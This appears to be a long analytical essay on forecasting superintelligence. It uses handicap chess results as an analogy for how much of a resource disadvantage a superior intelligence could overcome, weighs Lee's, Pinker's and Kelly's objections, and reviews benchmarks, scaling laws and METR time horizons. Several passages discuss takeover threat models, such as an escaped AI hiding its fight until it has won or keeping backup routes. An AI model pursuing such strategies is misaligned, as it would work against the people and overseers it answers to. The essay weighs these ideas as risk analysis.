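We can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing where its skill came from. Engineers wrote the rules that Deep Blue used to judge positions when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Leela Chess Zero, a more recent program, learned by playing against itself. An amateur can expect to lose to either program without knowing which one they are playing.

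### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should drop about one point, by losing once or drawing twice.

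In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave Stockfish's rating as 3,545 and the top human player Magnus Carlsen's as 2,839. The Elo formula converts that 706-point gap into an expected score of 0.98 for Stockfish. But the two ratings come from separate pools of players, and ratings are only comparable within a pool. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction within it the same. Programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs, so there are few games from which to work out how their scale lines up with the human one.

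Ratings differ a lot even between pools of human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) uses a single set of games against strong players to rate one version of the program at 2,582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and 3,036 on the blitz scale of the website Chess.com. If both ratings were on the same scale, the 454-point gap would mean an expected score of 93% for the higher-rated player.

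So the ratings are a poor guide to how far ahead the programs are. Another way to find out is to have a program start the game with fewer pieces and see how many it has to give up before people start to win.

### Starting without a knight or a rook

Players call such a handicap "odds". By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39. Until recently, an extra knight was enough for a grandmaster, a holder of the highest title in chess, to beat superhuman programs. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes a match he played at these odds against the program Komodo. He blundered away his extra knight in the first game and lost badly, but still won the match easily.

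Leela's developers did better by training a network specially for these games, as Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) explains. The table combines its figures with later ones from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and from posts by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap versions of Leela on his home computers. A time of 3+2 means the human has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

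| Program and handicap | Human opponents | Time | Program's wins, draws, losses | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, knight | Grandmasters, in three matches | 15+10 | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| Leela before special training, knight | David Navara, elite grandmaster | Mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Leela, knight | Awonder Liang, rated about the same as Navara | Mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Leela, knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
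| Leela, knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2,473 | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Leela, knight | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | No losses in about 180 games | About 92% |
| Leela, rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2,714 | Mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Leela, rook | 17 players, average 2,166 | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Leela, queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2,700 at blitz | 3+1 | Lost 20–14 | 41% |

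Leela's results at piece odds depend heavily on the time limit. At rook odds, it performed like a player rated 2,909 in the blitz games and 2,321 in the long ones, although it moved at blitz speed in both. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more. Kaufman estimates that a strong grandmaster, rated about 2,600, would be evenly matched with Leela at knight odds in long games.

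The long games also show how Leela overcomes its handicap. After the tournament in Jerusalem, which offered prize money, Kaufman checked the players' accuracy, a measure of how closely their moves match those of a top program. Every player who won at rook odds scored at least 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. Its skill can make up for the missing rook only because people make mistakes, and against perfect play it would almost certainly lose whatever it did.

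If a superintelligence started with few resources, what it could achieve would likewise depend partly on how often its opponents made mistakes and whether they had time to think. People who attribute godlike powers to such a machine seldom say how large a disadvantage it could overcome, or against which opponents.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports an experiment that seemed to show that a superhuman program's handicap need not be very large for an amateur to beat it. titotal's estimated rating was 1,100, which by the Elo formula gave about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in an even game. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by exchanging pieces whenever possible. Exchanges increased titotal's relative lead in material, from 30% at the start (39 points against 30) to 50% once both sides had lost their knights and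 bishops (27 against 18). They also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. But when Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

titotal concluded that enough resources will beat any intelligence. This is probably true, but the experiment made the amount look too small. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, which is a bad policy when only a mistake can save you. Leela's handicap versions learned to exploit human errors, and Kaufman says that people now need to be close to international master strength, one title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela gives up its queen. Anyone who had taken titotal's result as a law about intelligence and queens would have been wrong within two years.

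Leela still loses when its handicap is large enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life reports beating it on about the tenth attempt, when it started without its bishops and knights. The post warns that results from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength, since people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, and many match its speed.

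An extra piece is also worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a strong master, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. By analogy, armies and money would protect people from a clever opponent only to the extent that people used them competently.

### Lee's case against the chess model

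In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI, Lee argues that chess has misled people about AI. A small advantage in skill can decide a chess game because both sides start with equal forces, but he says an AI trying to take over the world would start far behind governments and large companies. Lee adds that brilliant people have not usually gained power. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but political leaders stayed in charge because building a bomb or intercepting enemy messages took resources only a government could mobilise.

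Leela's results show that a skilled player can win from an unequal start, but they don't show whether an escaped AI's disadvantage would be like missing a knight or like missing nearly every piece. titotal observes that outnumbered generals have won battles, and that the real world has secrets, new inventions and betrayals, which all favour the cleverer side. But titotal also notes that cleverness is little help against a missile heading for the AI's server farm. One reader replied that a clever AI would hide the fight until it had won. Lee's wartime examples are weaker than they look, because Fermi and Turing were trying to defeat the Axis, not to replace Roosevelt or Churchill.

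Lee's second point is that chess players see the whole board, while generals and inventors must act on incomplete information. Programs have since beaten the best humans at several games with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that a program called Obscuro beat the top-ranked player 16–4. In Stratego, a board game about war, the players' pieces can start in more than 10³³ arrangements hidden from the opponent. The program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by a large margin. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game that was trained in seven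 days on four graphics chips and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

Hidden information is therefore not a barrier in itself. But in the matches with published scores, these programs scored between 64% and 80%, well below the 99% that an 800-point gap implies, so a prediction that they will win any particular game is more likely to be wrong. The games also had fixed rules, and the programs could practise in simulation. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs at more than 40 million frames a second, and nobody has a simulator like that for a war or an election.

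This leads to what I think is Lee's best point, that progress in the real world needs physical trial and error.

Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament, and Lee expects a machine that designs new technology to need experiments too. Bostrom replied to him that a smarter designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are slightly off, as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee argued that every simulation simplifies, and that only a physical test can show whether it simplified the right things. A reader answered that engineers do not build skyscrapers by watching prototypes collapse. Engineers can rely on well-tested theory, as Bethe did in his calculation about the atmosphere. A designer has much less of it to rely on for a new drug or a political campaign.

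Lee also quotes the military saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. A planner can allow for that by preparing alternatives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs too many unlikely things to happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the story tries several routes and keeps backups. Stockfish also prepares alternatives, by working out replies to many of its opponent's possible moves. But alternatives require resources, so the argument again depends on how many the AI would have.

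Finally, Lee notes that anyone can get an even chance of winning against a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the copy's moves. He concludes that the real contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Barak and Edelman frame the contest the same way in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. This is a serious reply to anyone who imagines a lone machine against unaided humans. It works in chess because either side can use Stockfish. One of the main disagreements between Lee and Yudkowsky is whether a superintelligent adviser would be as willing to help.

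### Goals and track records

We can predict that Stockfish will win because we know its goal and have seen it beat players better than ourselves. If we don't know a program's goal, even a long record of its games can mislead us. When Leela is far behind, it will often accept a draw by repeating moves. In the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a blitz match in which Leela started each game without a rook. Nakamura had two wins, five draws and seven losses. A much weaker player in the same thread then played 14 games on the same terms. He won none but also drew five. In the drawn games he posted, he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth. Someone who assumed that Leela always plays for a win would not have expected those draws.

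We can predict a program's results from its record only if the record also covers the kind of opponent it will face. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exposed a weakness in superhuman Go programs that a person could exploit unaided. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a version of the program KataGo retrained against such attacks still lost 56% of its games to a new attack.

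We would not know a general superintelligence's goal unless its developers had managed to set it, so Yudkowsky and Soares predict only that it would get whatever it was aiming for. That prediction also assumes superior skill at the things that bring power, such as persuasion, strategy and engineering. According to the objection, we have no grounds for that assumption. A superintelligence would have that skill by definition, but the definition does not establish that anyone will build one, or how large a handicap it could overcome. Only evidence of what machines can do in those domains could establish that. People got such evidence for chess by playing against the programs, without first having to find out how humans became able to play.

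## Whether today's AI systems are a second case

When Cegłowski gave his talk in 2016, humans were the only known case of general intelligence. The best programs could play Go or label photographs, but no program did both well. A single language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. If such models are generally intelligent, the objection's first premise, that humans are the only known case, is out of date, and researchers have a second case that they can retrain and test repeatedly.

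In the autumn of 2026 Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about whether it makes sense to call a machine more intelligent than a person. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI on 20 September. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks formal debates reward clever put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides, and he gave his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

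### A mechanism or a quantity

In a passage Alexander quotes in full, Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, then to clever humans, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

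Pinker had explained this view at greater length four years earlier, in an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. In his example, the same basketball strategy can be clever or stupid depending on whether you want to win or lose, and on whether you play by professional or college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets" but no all-powerful superintelligence.

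Pinker accepts that people have a general factor of intelligence. He compares it to horsepower, which is meaningful but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is good, but it also helps his opponents. Someone who knows only that one car has 400 horsepower and another has 100 can predict which will pull a heavy trailer up a hill faster. They couldn't tell from horsepower whether either car can float. A forecaster can therefore do without knowing the mechanism as long as the new task resembles the tasks the number was based on.

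Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He compared the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top. Every living species has survived equally long, so biologists now draw the family tree as a disc, with cockroaches and people both on the rim. Kelly thinks minds differ in the same way. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He expected AI to produce many new kinds of thinking that would be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, much as engineers produced a kind of flying that no bird uses.

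Like Hoel, Kelly expected trade-offs to stop a general-purpose mind from outperforming specialised ones. This has held in chess, where Stockfish still plays far better than any language model. But general models have overtaken specialised programs in many other areas, including translation and much of programming, because what a model learns from one kind of text often helps with another.

Kelly's argument about limits is weaker. He says that every known physical quantity is finite, so intelligence must be finite too, and he asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. But we can know that a limit exists without knowing how close we are to it. The speed of light, for example, is finite but more than 20 million times a sprinter's top speed.

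Aaronson tried to show that "superintelligence" has a clear meaning even if nobody can define intelligence. He imagined a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. The program could be a brain simulation, like Hanson's ems. Aaronson then added fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, and asked whether such a group would not soon dominate the planet's intellectual life.

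Pinker replied that in many areas Einstein was not exceptional. In the early 1950s Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity, and Pinker said a machine that produced such advice in seconds would not deserve to be called superintelligent. Pinker also argued that extra speed hardly helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster gets only about ten units further. In the comments Aaronson pointed out that the imaginary Einstein has the real one's talent for looking in the right places, so he doesn't have to search every theory. That answers Pinker's argument about speed. The world government example shows only that a superintelligence would need more than one kind of expert, and Aaronson had already included others.

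### Comparing a model with its predecessor and with a person

Alexander thinks he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He reminds Pinker of an earlier dispute. Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker doubted it, partly because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 got the trophies right, and by the autumn of 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

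Alexander's first comparison is easier to defend than his last. GPT-6 beats GPT-3 at practically everything, so it comes out ahead however we weight the skills. A person and a model each beat the other at something, so which one comes out ahead depends on the weights. Suppose a model scores 95 out of 100 at mathematics and 40 at handling objects, while a person scores 60 and 90. The person wins 75 to 67.5 if the two skills count equally, but the model wins 78.5 to 69 if mathematics counts for 70% of the total.

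There may be no single day when AI passes human intelligence. But a superintelligence would beat people under any reasonable weighting of tasks, as GPT-6 beats GPT-3, so Pinker's argument does not rule one out. Writing in Ayn Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism. Robbins also asks of Alexander's superhuman machine, "Smarter at what?", a question Alexander can answer with a list of tasks.

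Alexander's argument also requires AI progress to continue past the human level. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, including just below us. This is a good reply to someone who is confident that AI will stop at the human level, but it is incomplete as a forecast, because if we don't know where the ceiling is, we also don't know how far above us it is.

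Learning from human writing need not limit language models to about the human level. A program that perfectly imitated the moves of an average chess player would be an average chess player, but the writing on the internet comes from millions of people who know different things. It also includes the results of experiments that no writer could have guessed, so a system that predicts all of it well needs to know more than any one of those people. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a model can be rewarded for a correct proof whether or not anyone has written it before.

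Williams reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and that others have since verified it. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. No human text contained a proof to copy, so learning from human writing did not limit Claude to what humans had already written. The proof is weaker evidence about subjects where no computer can check the answer, such as politics or persuasion. In those subjects, imitation may still limit what AI systems can do.

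### Do scores rise together?

Alexander says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events most accurately, often without being trained specifically for these tasks. If an AI system were just a collection of gadgets, we would expect a model that is good at law to be no better than others at chemistry. He adds that researchers have found a general factor in rats and across primate species, so it is not unique to humans.

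Researchers have tested the claim about AI by analysing models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as if the models were people taking an IQ test. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculate how strongly the scores correlate, meaning how far the models that do better on one also do better on the other. An analysis from April 2026 covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations between pairs of eight of the benchmarks were positive. On a core set of five benchmarks, taken by 19 of the models, a single number per model accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. In 2023, David Ilić had found a similar pattern in more than a thousand models, with one factor accounting for 85% of the variation. However, Ryan Burnell and his colleagues needed three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) to describe how 29 models did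 on 27 tasks.

These percentages overstate the case for a single ability, because the samples mix old models with new ones and small ones with large ones. If you tested children aged four to sixteen together, those with larger vocabularies would also run faster, but mostly because they were older, not because vocabulary and running depend on the same mental ability. Similarly, more computing power, more data and better training improve all of a newer model's skills at once. Comparing models of the same date and size is a better test, and it shows the differences between skills more clearly. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that, after accounting for general capability, the next largest pattern in the scores separated Anthropic's models from others. Anthropic's models were better at long tasks with tools and worse at mathematics and interpreting images, a pattern he called "Claudiness".

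The reason the scores rise together may not matter for forecasting. If developers keep improving all the inputs at once, the next model will probably be better at most things, as Alexander predicts. The reason matters more for inferring an untested ability from tested ones.

*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, argues that such inferences are risky for AI. People have a general factor largely because they all have roughly the same kind of brain. An AI has a different design, so its abilities need not be correlated as ours are. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but could not represent a client over several meetings, because it had no long-term memory. An agent running on GPT-4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft but could not build a house, because it could hardly see. The same reasoning explains why language models have a general factor among themselves,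 since most of them share one basic design and much of their training data. It does not support putting models and people on the same scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, much as chess ratings link players who have never met. It assumes that a model with capability C will score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply its scores rise with capability. The Elo formula for chess ratings uses the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the results.

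On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model rated 130 should score about 12%, one rated 150 should score 50%, and one rated 174 should score about 92%. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In November 2026 it reported 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5.2 was somewhat ahead of the trend.

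The index supports Alexander's claim that models keep improving over a wide range of tests. It can't show whether intelligence is one quantity, because the formula gives each model a single number whether or not one number describes it well. As with IQ, a score of 174 doesn't mean that a model is 16% more capable than one that scores 150. The scale's fixed points are two AI models, so it has no mark for the human level. Kelly complained in 2017 that nobody had a measure by which AI was improving exponentially. The index now provides a measure, but a steady rise of 14 points a year could count as linear or exponential progress, depending on how much capability one thinks a point represents.

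### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most careful version of Kelly and Pinker's view. They reject the "linear model", in which AI moves up a scale from narrow to human-level to superhuman. A classic example is the graph in Yudkowsky (2008), *My Childhood Role Model*, which places Einstein just above the village idiot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that anyone who wants such a scale must list all kinds of tasks, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. One scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable scheme would give a very different figure.

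Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI strange, meaning that AI combines abilities and failures in ways we are not used to. An image classifier that is right nearly all the time may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Researchers can also make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and his colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This finding challenges critics who take such errors as proof that these systems understand nothing. Humans also make ridiculous mistakes when they see optical illusions.

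Neither a single bizarre failure nor a single impressive score, such as a high IQ, can therefore settle whether an AI system has general intelligence. In 2003, for example, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that recognised the usual formats of IQ questions. It scored above the human average of 100 on some tests but could do nothing else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when, relying on the psychologist Howard Gardner, they say that different intellectual skills correlate poorly even within a species. In people, scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and often substantially. They argue that a single scale loses a lot of information if the correlations are weak. By the same reasoning, it loses less when they are strong, as they are among language models of different generations.

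But their main point holds for comparisons between AI and people, where unevenness is easy to find. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months later, eleven leading models took a test called ClockBench, which involves reading the time from pictures of analog clocks. The best model read 13% of the clocks correctly, compared with 89% for people. Developers can usually fix a weakness like this once they know about it, and newer models may read clocks well, but that does not make the next weakness easier to predict.

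Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to remain uneven. They think we will probably remain better at some things as long as machines are built differently from us, so a broad system with superhuman strengths and odd gaps is much more likely than one that beats us at virtually everything. Williams considers this unevenness a responsible reason to doubt the usual forecasts, but thinks it affects how far and how fast AI will go, not the direction. Gaps would not make a system safe, because a machine that could design a virus would be dangerous even if it could not fold a towel.

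### Has human-level general intelligence arrived?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard, which would make them a second case. They say we call people intelligent without requiring them to be perfect, to know every subject or to think as we do, so we should not require these things of a machine. Part of their evidence is a 2025 experiment in which people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a program at the same time, and then judged which was the human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had been instructed to adopt a persona.

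Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached a different answer in October 2025 by defining general intelligence as the abilities of a well-educated adult. They divided these abilities into ten equally weighted areas, such as reading, reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing long-term memories. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its total is weak evidence about the best current models. The scores for each area are more interesting, because the total alone would hide that both models lacked an ability every healthy adult has.

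The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026) that AI does not think or reason as humans do and that researchers need better ways to measure what it can do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because even human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to learn anything. If LeCun is right, the objection's first premise is false for a different reason, because there would not be even one case of general intelligence.

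Philosophers sometimes set another kind of requirement. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind who holds that AI machines are just computers. In Arnold's summary, Crane thinks that a mind belongs to an organism with a point of view, and that a point of view is hard to find in a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once. Crane may be right about minds, but the objection to reasoning about superintelligence concerns what a machine could do, and a system with no point of view can still prove a theorem or break into a computer.

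The disagreement is mostly about which abilities the term "general intelligence" should cover. Today's models can clearly solve problems in very many domains, but they do less well at learning, the other part of general intelligence. A model can pick up a new game or an invented language from a few pages of instructions, but its parameters normally stay fixed during use, so it keeps what it has learned only if someone saves notes for it or retrains it. On balance, today's models are a second case of general intelligence, though an uneven one. Someone who requires lasting learning from experience can reasonably say they don't quite qualify.

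### How independent is the second case?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the way AI and humans arrive at similar abilities to convergent evolution, as when birds and bats evolved flight separately. The analogy has a serious flaw, because language models learned nearly everything they know from people. They acquired their arithmetic, law and chemistry from writing in which humans had already worked out how to count, argue and experiment. A critic can therefore say that AI only extends the human case rather than providing a second one.

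How much this matters depends on what produced human intelligence, so part of the objection still applies. If Henrich is right that cumulative culture was the main cause, models have inherited that cause from us and are hardly an independent case. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that the main cause was greater capacity, models are a largely separate example of how capacity leads to general intelligence, because theirs comes from layers of artificial neurons and large amounts of computing power.

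The way models learn does look independent of ours. Pinker noted in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson that GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, equivalent to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child speaks quite well after three years. GPT-3 also learned without anyone to talk to, whereas hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television. Pinker rightly used these facts to argue that GPT-3 is a bad theory of the human mind. They are also the best reasons to think there is more than one way to acquire language.

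Having many AI models adds less evidence than it seems to. Developers use similar designs, similar text and often each other's outputs, so if one model has a trait, the rest probably have it too. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases such a sample is equivalent to as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between them. For 39 models, that is about 1.1 independent cases if the correlation is 0.9, and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value of r for a question this broad, but hundreds of language models are probably closer to one extra case than to hundreds.

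Even one partly independent case can rule out supposed requirements for intelligence. In 2016 Cegłowski could not say whether sleep, emotions or a long childhood were essential to a mind. Language models do advanced mathematics without sleeping, growing up or having a body, and they did not evolve under pressure from predators or competition for mates. Those things may have been essential to the evolution of the people whose writing the models learned from, but they are not essential in the system that does the thinking. Broad competence can come from gradient descent on a large body of text, which is very unlike natural selection.

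The selection effect is also absent here, because we could easily have found that neural networks never got beyond recognising pictures. They got much further, which is evidence that general abilities are not extremely hard to produce, at least for engineers who start with a vast amount of human writing.

A more independent case would be a system that learned without that text. The chess program AlphaZero learned from only the rules and games against itself, but it learned only board games. In 2021 DeepMind came somewhat closer with agents trained in a simulated world of ramps, blocks and coloured balls. They practised about 700,000 games in 4,000 landscapes without any human examples, and could then manage versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never played. When an agent did not know what to do, it often tried things out until something worked. But the agents were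 general only within a small world that people had designed, with goals that people had chosen.

Hassabis has proposed a different test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A success would show that a model can invent a deep theory, but the model would still have learned physics from physicists, so it would not be an independent case. An independent case would require a population of artificial agents that began with no human language or knowledge, developed a way to communicate, and accumulated discoveries over many generations until they could solve problems their designers had never thought of. Nobody has produced anything like this. If somebody does, they can rerun the experiment with a different climate, a smaller brain or no rivals to find out which proposed causes of human intelligence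 are enough to produce it.

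## How well AI capabilities have been predicted, and what that means for risk

Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply to the objection is that failing to predict a capability does not show that it will be absent. People who have no idea what a superintelligence could do should not find their ignorance reassuring. But ignorance does not show that disaster is likely either, and forecasters have predicted some things about AI very accurately and others very badly.

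### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its computing power, size or data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

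L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it only to 1.75.

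OpenAI used a similar formula while developing GPT-4. It accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise after learning how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

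Loss is easier to predict than a particular ability because it averages over a huge number of guesses about every subject in the text. A model might suddenly learn to do long division without visibly changing that average. Engineers can use a scaling law without knowing how human intelligence arose, or even why the law holds, but they can use it to forecast only how well the next model will predict text.

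### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models could not do a task at all and larger ones could. They called these abilities "emergent" and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

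Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability p, and scores only if all ten are right. Its expected score is p¹⁰, which rises from 0.1% to 11% as p goes from 50% to 80%, then to 90% as p reaches 99%. The score barely moves for a long time and then leaps, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests involved two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly.

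Later work supported both sides. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and his colleagues found that models did no better than chance on some tests until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and his colleagues showed that they could often predict a supposedly sudden ability by comparing many existing models on other tests.

Schaeffer's explanation suggests that forecasters can predict progress more easily if they know which underlying skill to measure. It is less reassuring about risk, because many real tasks succeed only if every step does. A hacker who gets nine of the ten necessary steps right does not get in. Even if a model's reliability at each step improves smoothly, its chance of completing the whole attack can go from negligible to likely within a model generation or two.

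### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and times those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to show how its success rate changes as the tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI system works on them, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

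The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. They found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster who rounded 50 minutes up to an hour in March 2025 and extended the trend by twenty months, to November 2026, would have predicted about 2.9 doublings, or a horizon of about seven hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)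 reported horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly four times the forecast. Getting from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes a doubling every 4.2 months.

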